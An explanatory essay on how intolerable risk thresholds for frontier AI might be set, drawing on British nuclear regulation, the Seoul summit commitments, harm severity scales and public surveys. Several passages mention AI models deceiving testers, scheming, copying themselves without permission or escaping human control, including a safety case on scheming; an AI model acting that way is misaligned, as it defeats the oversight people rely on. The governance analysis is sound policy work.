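# Intolerable Risk Thresholds for AI: How Public Opinion and Expert Judgement Are Combined to Set Red Lines

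## What an intolerable risk threshold is

An intolerable risk threshold is the level of risk at which nobody may develop or use an AI system without first reducing the risk. Setting one requires settling how much risk from AI is too much and who should decide. Governments and AI companies began to address these questions seriously in 2024, mainly for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They worry mostly about large harms, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, helping criminals attack a power grid, or escaping its developers' control.

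Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In everyday speech, people often use the word for severity alone. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave the example of a horse approaching a high fence. Spectators who call the jump risky may mean only that a fall would be nasty, however unlikely it is. A threshold needs a probability and a severity, as well as a period and a population, so "no more than a 1% chance" is meaningless unless it specifies the harm, the period and the people at risk.

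The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people then counts the same as one certain death, because the expected toll of each is one. Many people would not regard those as the same, and regulators often don't either. They tend to set several pairs of probability and severity, with a lower permitted probability for a larger accident.

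### Four kinds of limit

A **risk threshold** states the limit directly, as the probability and severity of a harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper leaves both numbers blank.

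A **capability threshold** sets the limit by what a model can do. A typical one requires the developer to add stronger security and monitoring, or stop, if a model can meaningfully help a novice create and deploy a biological weapon. AI companies mostly use this kind of threshold because testers can check a capability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. But capability is only part of risk, since the same model is much more dangerous as a free download than on a secure server with a few vetted users. Koessler and colleagues complained that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to catastrophe but seldom how likely that is, which can make the limits stricter than the risk warrants.

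A **training-compute threshold** is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easy to measure and even to forecast before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

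A **red line** is a limit on a capability, behaviour or use that may not be crossed, whatever the safeguards or benefits. An example would be a rule that no AI system may ever copy itself to new machines without human permission.

The term "red line" causes confusion because people use it in two senses. Some mean a capability that a model must not have at all. Others mean a forbidden use or outcome, such as a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, which doesn't restrict the underlying capability. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, includes both senses, describing red lines as boundaries on capabilities, impact or types of use. Here, the term also covers both, but only when the limit is unconditional. An intolerable risk threshold is a limit that good enough safeguards can satisfy. Journalists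 use "red line" more loosely. When governments agreed in 2024 to look for thresholds beyond which AI would be too dangerous without safeguards, Computer Weekly's headline was *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

An intolerable risk threshold can be a risk threshold, a capability threshold or a mixture of the two. The term "intolerable" refers to what happens at the limit, while "risk" and "capability" refer to what is measured. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capabilities for day-to-day decisions. They recommend using both because risk is what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

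### Three bands of risk

Older industries faced the same problem decades earlier, and many settled on two limits instead of one. The best-documented case is British nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He wanted the evaluation to rest on public opinion, but thought people had too little information to form one. HSE published its account in 1988, invited comments and printed them, then revised the account in 1992 after Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point.

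The scheme divides risk into three bands. Risks in the top band are so great that society must refuse them altogether. Risks in the bottom band are so small that nobody needs to spend money reducing them further. Risks in the wide middle band are tolerable, provided the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people live with a risk for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, rather than accepting it roughly as it is.

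The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, gives each boundary in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) as one person's chance of dying in a year because of activities on the site.

| Band | Member of the public | Worker on the site | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 a year | Above 1 in 1,000 a year | The operator must cut the risk; the regulator considers closure |
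| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | The operator must make the risk ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Inspectors need not press for more |

The regulator's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, applies to each individual, but the unit is often misreported. Koessler and colleagues give the figures for the public "per plant-year", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats this. A reader could take that to mean the chance that a plant kills anyone in a year. If a plant had 1,000 neighbours, all exactly at the limit, it would kill one of them every ten years on average.

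HSE set these numbers largely by looking at risks people already ran, a method called revealed preference. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and smaller groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran more. HSE made that the limit for workers and divided it by ten for the public, which happened to match the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower boundary it chose 1 in a million, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, reasoning that a risk that small does not make people change their behaviour. Barnes had wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for any large industrial plant and adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could meet it.

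ALARP matters most in the middle band. An operator may reject a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and must show a greater disproportion the closer the risk is to the upper limit. Below the lower boundary of 1 in a million, inspectors may focus elsewhere, but the law still requires any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Critics of ALARP, whom Koessler and colleagues cite, call it vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

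ONR's figures, including the upper limits, are guides for its inspectors, except for certain radiation doses that are legal limits. An old plant that exceeds a guideline limit may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement exists in the short term, but ONR then expects a plan for reducing the risk and considers closing the plant. ONR also warns inspectors against arguments over small adjustments to a calculation, because moving an estimate from one side of a target to the other does not make an unsafe plant safe.

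HSE later extended the scheme to other industries and reported in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that respondents to its consultation generally approved. ONR kept the same three bands and figures in the revision it put out for consultation in 2026, but renamed the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level".

The 2026 draft sets a separate limit for large accidents. The yearly chance that accidents at a site cause 100 or more deaths should stay below 1 in 100,000, with a lower boundary of 1 in 10 million. This kind of limit probably transfers to AI better than the limit on risk to an individual, which depends on engineers working out the exposure of identifiable people near a nuclear plant. A model with users all over the world has no such neighbours, and the harms that most worry governments would affect many people at once.

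### How the phrase entered AI policy

"Intolerable" became a term of AI policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

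Under the text, a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how it set them and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. If it cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to publish all this in safety policies before the next summit, in France.

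The text gives much less detail about who decides. Thresholds should have input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". In the last of the eight commitments, each company agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks and its safety policy. Under this wording, a company could meet the commitment by explaining that the public takes no part.

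The next day, ministers from 27 states and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to have proposals before the French summit. The statement never uses the word "intolerable" and sets no numerical thresholds. It names two areas of concern: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

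Companies later published safety policies, but Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, these typically contained no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. They also found no established way for outsiders to validate a company's pre-release decision that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose experts agreed that releasing a certain model would raise the chance of a successful biological attack by 0.01 percentage points. Estimating that figure takes knowledge of biology, terrorism and what the model can do. Whether society should accept the increase depends on what people would gain from the model, how they weigh an unlikely catastrophe against ordinary benefits, and whether the people at risk are the ones who gain. Experts have views on these questions too, but their training gives those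 views no special authority.

HSE built its nuclear scheme on this distinction. It conceded that many specialists thought risk figures too uncertain, and too difficult for the public to grasp, but it rejected the conclusion that specialists should therefore keep the subject to themselves. It wrote that the last word on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks", who are entitled to the best technical advice, and not to experts alone. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits. It thought society should settle such a decision as it settles others that redistribute gains and losses, through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts.

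Koessler and colleagues reach a similar position on AI. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. They urge companies to start experimenting with thresholds, but regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set them. A company has a financial stake in the answer, and once it has built a model, it has a strong incentive to judge the estimated risk acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance removes that incentive, but Koessler and colleagues admit that it creates a new one to bias the risk estimate.

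One objection is that estimating a risk cannot be cleanly separated from deciding whether to accept it. HSE's own document supports this, because its estimates depend on choices that are not purely technical, beginning with which harm to count. To compare radiation with other dangers, HSE treated all deaths alike, while acknowledging that this biased the comparison against radiation, which mostly shortens lives years later. When Barnes proposed a limit on the average risk to a plant's workers, HSE declined to make it a standard because the average would change depending on whether the operator included temporary staff and contractors.

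Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes tend to produce a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. Somebody must then choose which end of the range to compare with the limit. ONR tells its inspectors to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets a target. That rule is sensible, but it puts a judgement about how much safety is worth into what looks like a calculation.

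What people will tolerate depends in turn on what they believe about the danger and on what engineers can achieve at reasonable cost, as the 1 in 100,000 benchmark for new reactors shows.

The objection shows that experts cannot give the public a value-free number to approve or reject, but estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are still different judgements. Two neighbours of a power station may believe the same estimate, and one may stay while the other moves away, without either being mistaken about the facts. Experts therefore need to state openly what they counted, whom they included and how cautious they were, and the public needs some say over those choices as well as the final limit. This matters more for AI than it did for reactors. HSE could check its limits against long records of deaths in mines, on roads and in homes, whereas an estimate of how often AI will help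 someone build a biological weapon rests on few events and many assumptions.

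## Choosing the harms and how to measure them

Anyone setting a threshold must first decide which harms it covers and what unit to measure them in. Britain's nuclear regulators mostly needed to count deaths, but AI can cause harm in many more ways, and the people working on thresholds have not agreed on which ones matter. Participants in the closed sessions of the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance, were still trying to build a shared understanding of which risks are unacceptable, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

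### The Berkeley list

In one of the more thorough attempts, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of severe inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system failure, a chain of unintended events, or several failures at once. The definition is broad enough to cover both a nerve-gas attack and a slow loss of trust in elections, but it doesn't specify how bad a harm must be to count as severe, or who decides that a change in values is unwelcome.

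Within that definition they chose eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber attacks
- model autonomy, meaning a loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation, such as personalised propaganda or fraud
- deception, especially of the people who test a model
- toxicity, including sexual images of children and of people who did not consent
- discrimination, for example in credit scoring
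- socioeconomic disruption, such as sudden mass unemployment

The categories overlap, since a highly autonomous model could also help with a cyber attack. The group left out environmental damage but said nobody should dismiss it. They justified the eight categories partly by saying that most company and government policies already prioritised them. That argument is weaker for the last three. Their own review of the policies at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI found that all three covered weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy, but only some covered persuasion and deception.

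The group had hoped to merge the existing classifications of AI harm into one, but gave up. They came to think that people in different positions see the same fault as different risks. A model's tendency to make things up threatens its developer's brand. A company that builds a product on the model may be unable to correct the fault without knowing what was in the training data. Users may come to rely on wrong answers, and a news organisation may worry about the whole supply of public information. Raman and colleagues concluded that any standard list should reflect national and cultural attitudes to risk as well as the research literature. They concede that companies' risk reports are harder to compare without a standard list.

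The paper's scope widened considerably after consultation. The group held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and published a draft that month, which dealt mainly with malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They invited comments and held an online workshop on 16 December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. The final version, published in February 2025, also covered toxicity, discrimination and economic harm, which may need neither an attacker nor an unusually capable model. Raman and colleagues say the workshop and emailed comments greatly influenced the revision. But they also cite the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out three days after the workshop, so it is hard to say how much of the change the consultation caused. The people they consulted were specialists and representatives of organisations,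 so the exercise is not evidence of which harms the general public would have chosen.

### What to count

Deaths are the easiest unit to compare across harms, but a death toll doesn't count people whom a faulty system sends to jail or refuses a loan. Raman and colleagues suggest that people's appetite for risk might look quite different if harm were measured by quality of life instead of lives lost.

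Money is the usual substitute for a direct measure of harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, using economic impact as a stand-in for how severe and how lasting each would be. It also mentions a health-based alternative, which scores each affected person from 0 to 1 on how badly the event damaged their health. If 1 means death, ten people at 0.5 count the same as five deaths. A drawback of using money is that the same financial loss can do more harm in one place than in another. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage a rich country could repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one.

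Harm to rights has no natural unit. An assessor can count the people whose privacy or vote a system has compromised, but the count doesn't measure how much each person lost. Scales for this kind of harm mostly use verbal descriptions.

### Severity scales

Harms from AI range from a stolen password to a pandemic, so severity scales tend to be logarithmic, with each level standing for a harm many times larger than the one below. In the simplest version, the bands are 1–9 deaths, 10–99, 100–999 and so on, and the level is the number of digits in the death toll. A linear scale with ten equal steps up to a million deaths would put every accident that killed fewer than 100,000 people on the bottom step.

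Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to use a scale of this general kind to judge how much harm AI might do over five years. MIT FutureTech publishes the full version, which has five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. The scale builds on a framework of AI harms from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Four of the ten kinds are below.

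| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
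| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

The financial bands each span a factor of 100, but losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fall into no band. The physical column is less regular. Its fourth level runs from about a hundred casualties to a million, so a threshold at "severe" would apply equally to a plane crash and a war.

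Where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. The method depends on each level being about equally severe across the kinds of harm, and the levels don't match well. Election interference shares a level with a loss of $10,000. Authoritarian lock-in shares a level with just over a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that 100 million might be a closer equivalent. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

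The implied price of a death also changes from level to level. The third level pairs one death with $1 million, while the top level pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which adapts a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering, uses about $10 million per death at most of its scale's six levels. At that price, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths rather than a million. Whether a $100 billion financial crash counts as a catastrophe therefore depends largely on which scale the assessor uses.

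The six levels of that second scale begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. After the first step, the boundaries grow by factors of roughly 34, 55, 89 and 144. These are successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. An ordinary logarithmic scale would multiply by the same factor every time. The stated reason for the widening steps is that damage from AI can cascade through society, but the starting point was also chosen to give bands of a practical size.

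Sources define "catastrophic" differently. It starts at a million deaths on the MIT scale and at 500 million on the six-level scale. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it starts when a harm affects about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, whether or not it kills them. The definition can change a study's findings. Saeri and colleagues compared risks by whether the experts gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

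### One limit or several, and over what period

A regulator could set one limit for all the harm a model might do, or a separate limit for each kind. A single limit requires converting every harm into one unit, and the exchange rates are hard to settle. Separate limits avoid the conversion, but the risks they permit add up. Suppose a society will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster each year, and there are ten equally likely ways for one to happen. Each can then have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Raman and colleagues adopt Koessler and colleagues' rule that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or types of harm, because unexamined ones still add to the total risk.

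A risk limit for a shorter period has to be a smaller number, because a 1% chance over ten years is roughly a 0.1% chance each year. A short period also makes slow harms easier to miss. A pandemic would be obvious within five years, while the decline of a profession or of trust in the courts might not be.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents on a five-level scale in 13 categories of harm. MIT cautions that this misses harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A threshold based on the worst single incident will miss them too.

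### Rare catastrophes and diffuse harms

Companies' safety policies mostly cover a few possible catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this focus in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It argues that many developers already have general policies for a broad range of risks, and that their frontier frameworks add further scrutiny for the most severe ones, which conventional methods may not handle.

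Raman and colleagues think this narrow focus neglects harms from the models people use now and lets companies avoid responsibility for long-term effects such as weaker democratic norms. They expect the most probable "insidious" harm to come from the combined effect of many AI systems in critical areas of life. There is some evidence that ordinary safeguards are falling short. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that recorded incidents of AI harm have surged in recent years. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, add that bias keeps turning up in deployed systems after years of attention. Neither point shows that a threshold would do better, since a harm can be common and serious without becoming suddenly intolerable at a particular level.

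*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on a range of safety measures, including thresholds set by a third party. In written comments, several experts thought thresholds would be especially useful for CBRN weapons and infrastructure, but hard to define for bias or effects on democracy. Still, between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed, depending on the risk, that thresholds would reduce it. However, they had been instructed to assume that the measure was legally required and carried out well under a competent regulator, which removes much of the difficulty described in the comments.

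Limits for catastrophes are hard to set because their probability is uncertain, although the unit of harm is fairly clear. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other specialists disputed even that wide range. Discrimination offers plenty of cases to observe, but it is difficult to decide how much is too much.

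One common test for bias compares how often two groups get a good outcome. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7, below the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that Raman and colleagues describe as a sign of little disparity. They add that the test means little unless it also covers people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The ratio doesn't measure how many people the lender turned away or how much the refusals harmed them, so severity needs a separate measure.

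Timing is a bigger obstacle. A laboratory can test before release whether a model helps people make a weapon, but a lending ratio exists only once a lender uses the system. Misinformation has the same problem. Raman and colleagues note that a model that invents facts is harmless to a novelist but dangerous in a hospital, and that the damage also depends on how far the false claim spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. In such cases they would rather bar a model from sensitive uses than halt its development. This seems the most sensible way to resolve the dispute. Diffuse harms belong on the list, but their limits will often have to apply to particular uses of a model.

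Including them in a calculation is harder still. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who include three of the Berkeley paper's five authors, consider only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. They exclude algorithmic bias and labour displacement, but note that some of the same methodological questions may arise there.

### What goes wrong later

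A claim about a harm is hard to check if the size of the harm is undefined. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It did not define severe harm in the safety case. In an earlier paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that would significantly harm humanity, and said that society should decide which ones qualify.

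It may be right that society should decide how much harm is intolerable, but it had not done so when outside reviewers needed a number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six chose its own definition: a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The reviewers held that a company has to make the scale of harm clear when society has reached no consensus. Because their definition covers only single incidents, it leaves out harms that accumulate gradually.

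Surveys have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm to AI systems themselves, among other risks, but their scale had no column for it, so they told the experts to adapt the human rights column. Many of the experts' comments showed that they found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main chart.

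A precise unit of harm, such as deaths, can also leave out serious harms. Suppose a government uses an AI system to read every citizen's messages and identify its critics, and nobody dies. This could reach the top level for privacy on the MIT scale, but the system would be acceptable under a threshold that limits only the chance of mass deaths, however accurately experts had estimated that chance.

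## Asking the public how much risk it accepts

Researchers can learn how much risk people accept by studying what they do or by asking them. They developed both methods for older technologies such as cars and nuclear power. AI is harder to assess because the harms that most worry governments haven't happened yet and people can't avoid them by declining to use the product.

### Studying what people do

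The American engineer Chauncey Starr set out the classic version of the revealed preference method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society finds a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident records are evidence of what people tolerate. He compared the chance of death per hour of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefit in money. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those they had no choice about. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

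HSE reasoned similarly when it based its limit for nuclear workers on the risk in Britain's most dangerous ordinary jobs. The weakness of the method is that people may face a risk without accepting it. A miner may not know the odds, or may have no other work available.

People's use of AI is a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk they accept, even when they are well informed. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that half of Australians use AI regularly, but only 30% believe its benefits outweigh its risks. Regular use does not show that people accept the risk of a catastrophe, because they cannot avoid that risk by not using AI. If a terrorist makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, someone who has never used a chatbot is in as much danger as someone who uses one every day. Usage may reveal something about people's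 tolerance for harms they can avoid, such as bad advice or a loss of privacy. The risk of a catastrophe is involuntary in Starr's sense, so a limit copied from voluntary activities such as driving or skiing would probably be too lax.

### Asking people directly

Starr assumed that society had already found an acceptable balance. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and commercial aviation. For each one, people could answer that the present risk was acceptable, that it could be some number of times higher, or that it would have to be some number of times lower. They thought many existing risks were too high, which suggests that accident records overstate what people tolerate. As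 in Starr's figures, they would accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial.

The sample was small and unrepresentative. Surveys like this one also let people demand that cars become ten times safer without paying for a safer car, and most people have little practice at thinking in very small probabilities.

Researchers can reduce these problems in two ways. They can ask whether the new technology should be as safe as a familiar industry, so that people don't have to reason about numbers. They can also ask about trade-offs, such as whether people would wait longer for a safer technology or accept a stated risk in return for a stated benefit.

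### The Australian survey

Researchers at the University of Queensland used both techniques in the 2025 round of their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which had 933 respondents. They compiled its technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gave the main results on risk:

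- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in developing advanced AI to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and extending people's lives by 20 years.

Noetel's article paraphrases the questions and doesn't describe the sampling or weighting. In an earlier round, in early 2024, the researchers recruited 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, and weighted the answers to match the population using census figures. With 933 people, chance could move a result near 50% by about three points either way, even in a perfectly random sample. That makes no difference to the 94% or the 80%, but the "half" who refused the bargain could be slightly more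 or less than half.

Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. Noetel concludes that AI poses at least 4,000 times the risk the public will tolerate, and that stronger regulation would help people to trust AI.

### What "as safe as flying" means in numbers

Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Someone who flies twice a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 15 million. HSE's boundary for a "broadly acceptable" risk is 1 in a million a year, and a passenger would have to take 30 flights a year to reach it.

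Noetel doesn't state whether respondents saw these figures, and most people probably don't know them. Many may have meant only "very safe". Others may have been thinking of the system around flying, with licensed pilots, crash investigators and regulators who can ground an aircraft. Noetel partly reads the answer this way, noting that aviation has its own regulation and arguing that the public expects the same for AI. That is a reasonable use of the 94%, but it doesn't give a regulator a numerical risk threshold.

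The choice of industry also greatly affects the result. When HSE drew up its nuclear limits, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a traffic accident, 1,500 times the risk from flying twice a year. A survey that used driving as its comparison might have found people just as willing to agree, and would have produced a far looser limit.

One way to convert a risk per flight into a limit for AI is to require that AI kill no more people on average than aviation does, about 150 a year. The yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people would then have to stay below about 1 in 6,700, and the chance of one that kills all eight billion people would have to stay below about 1 in 50 million. The second limit is about 8,000 times stricter because the disaster would kill 8,000 times as many people.

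### Whether the answers fit together

If all respondents answered both questions, and 94% wanted airline safety while only half refused the bargain with a 1% chance of catastrophe, then at least 44% wanted airline safety but did not refuse the bargain. These answers look contradictory, since 1% is 300,000 times the risk of one flight.

How a 1% risk of catastrophe compares with the aviation standard depends partly on the catastrophe that people imagined. A 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, or about 67 years of airline deaths, which is close to the aviation standard if the 1% covers the rest of the century. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which would take airlines more than 500,000 years to cause. Researchers' definitions of "catastrophic" differ just as widely, so a survey has to state which definition it uses and what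 period the risk covers.

People can also sensibly give both answers. The aviation question offers nothing in return for accepting more risk, so people have no reason to settle for less than a very high standard, whereas the bargain offers an end to climate change and 20 more years of life. Someone who generally wants AI to be as safe as flying might still accept more risk for benefits that large, much as a patient accepts an operation far more dangerous than any flight. Starr and Fischhoff both found that people accept more risk for more benefit.

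The delay question is limited evidence of how much risk people tolerate. Someone who supports the delay prefers a 0.5% risk in ten years to a 5% risk now, but may think 0.5% is intolerable too. The answer also depends on what people expect to lose by waiting. Only 30% of Australians in the study by Gillespie and colleagues thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so many may not see a long delay as a great sacrifice. That would help to explain why a majority supported even a 50-year delay, which many adults would not live to see end.

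The bargain comes closest to what a threshold needs because it specifies both the risk and the benefit. Taken literally, the result means that the typical Australian would accept a risk of at most around 1% in exchange for benefits that no AI company can promise. The limit would presumably be lower for ordinary benefits. But the question tested only one probability, so it can't show how much lower, or whether the people who refused 1% would have accepted 0.1%.

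A better design would randomly divide respondents into groups and offer each group a different risk, say 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, for the same benefit. The risk that half of a group accepts would estimate the typical limit. The design would also test whether people pay attention to the number. If about half refused at every level, they would be objecting to the idea of gambling with a catastrophe, and the 1% in the original question would mean very little. Some people might object on principle, and their answers would support a red line more than a threshold.

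### Worry and belief

Polls on AI are common, but most measure how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is. Neither shows how much risk people accept, since someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly likely may still want to go ahead with AI for the sake of new medicines.

Several polls in September 2026 came soon after public warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that increasingly autonomous systems could escape meaningful human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the leading companies to pace their work deliberately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked for stronger safeguards (Social Europe, 2026).

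On 13–15 September the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. In every country, between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity, according to the Ukrainian-language news site IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% thought destruction almost certain. Americans were more pessimistic, with 17% choosing "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

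Public First also asked a question closer to measuring risk tolerance: whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI is already "good enough", or continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. Between 31% and 40% wanted developers to continue.

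The answers to the two questions show that people who see a serious risk from AI do not always want a pause. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose to pause. Some of them may have been undecided, but others evidently had reasons for going on. IRTAFAX reports that nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

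CBS News and the pollster YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but overall they wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

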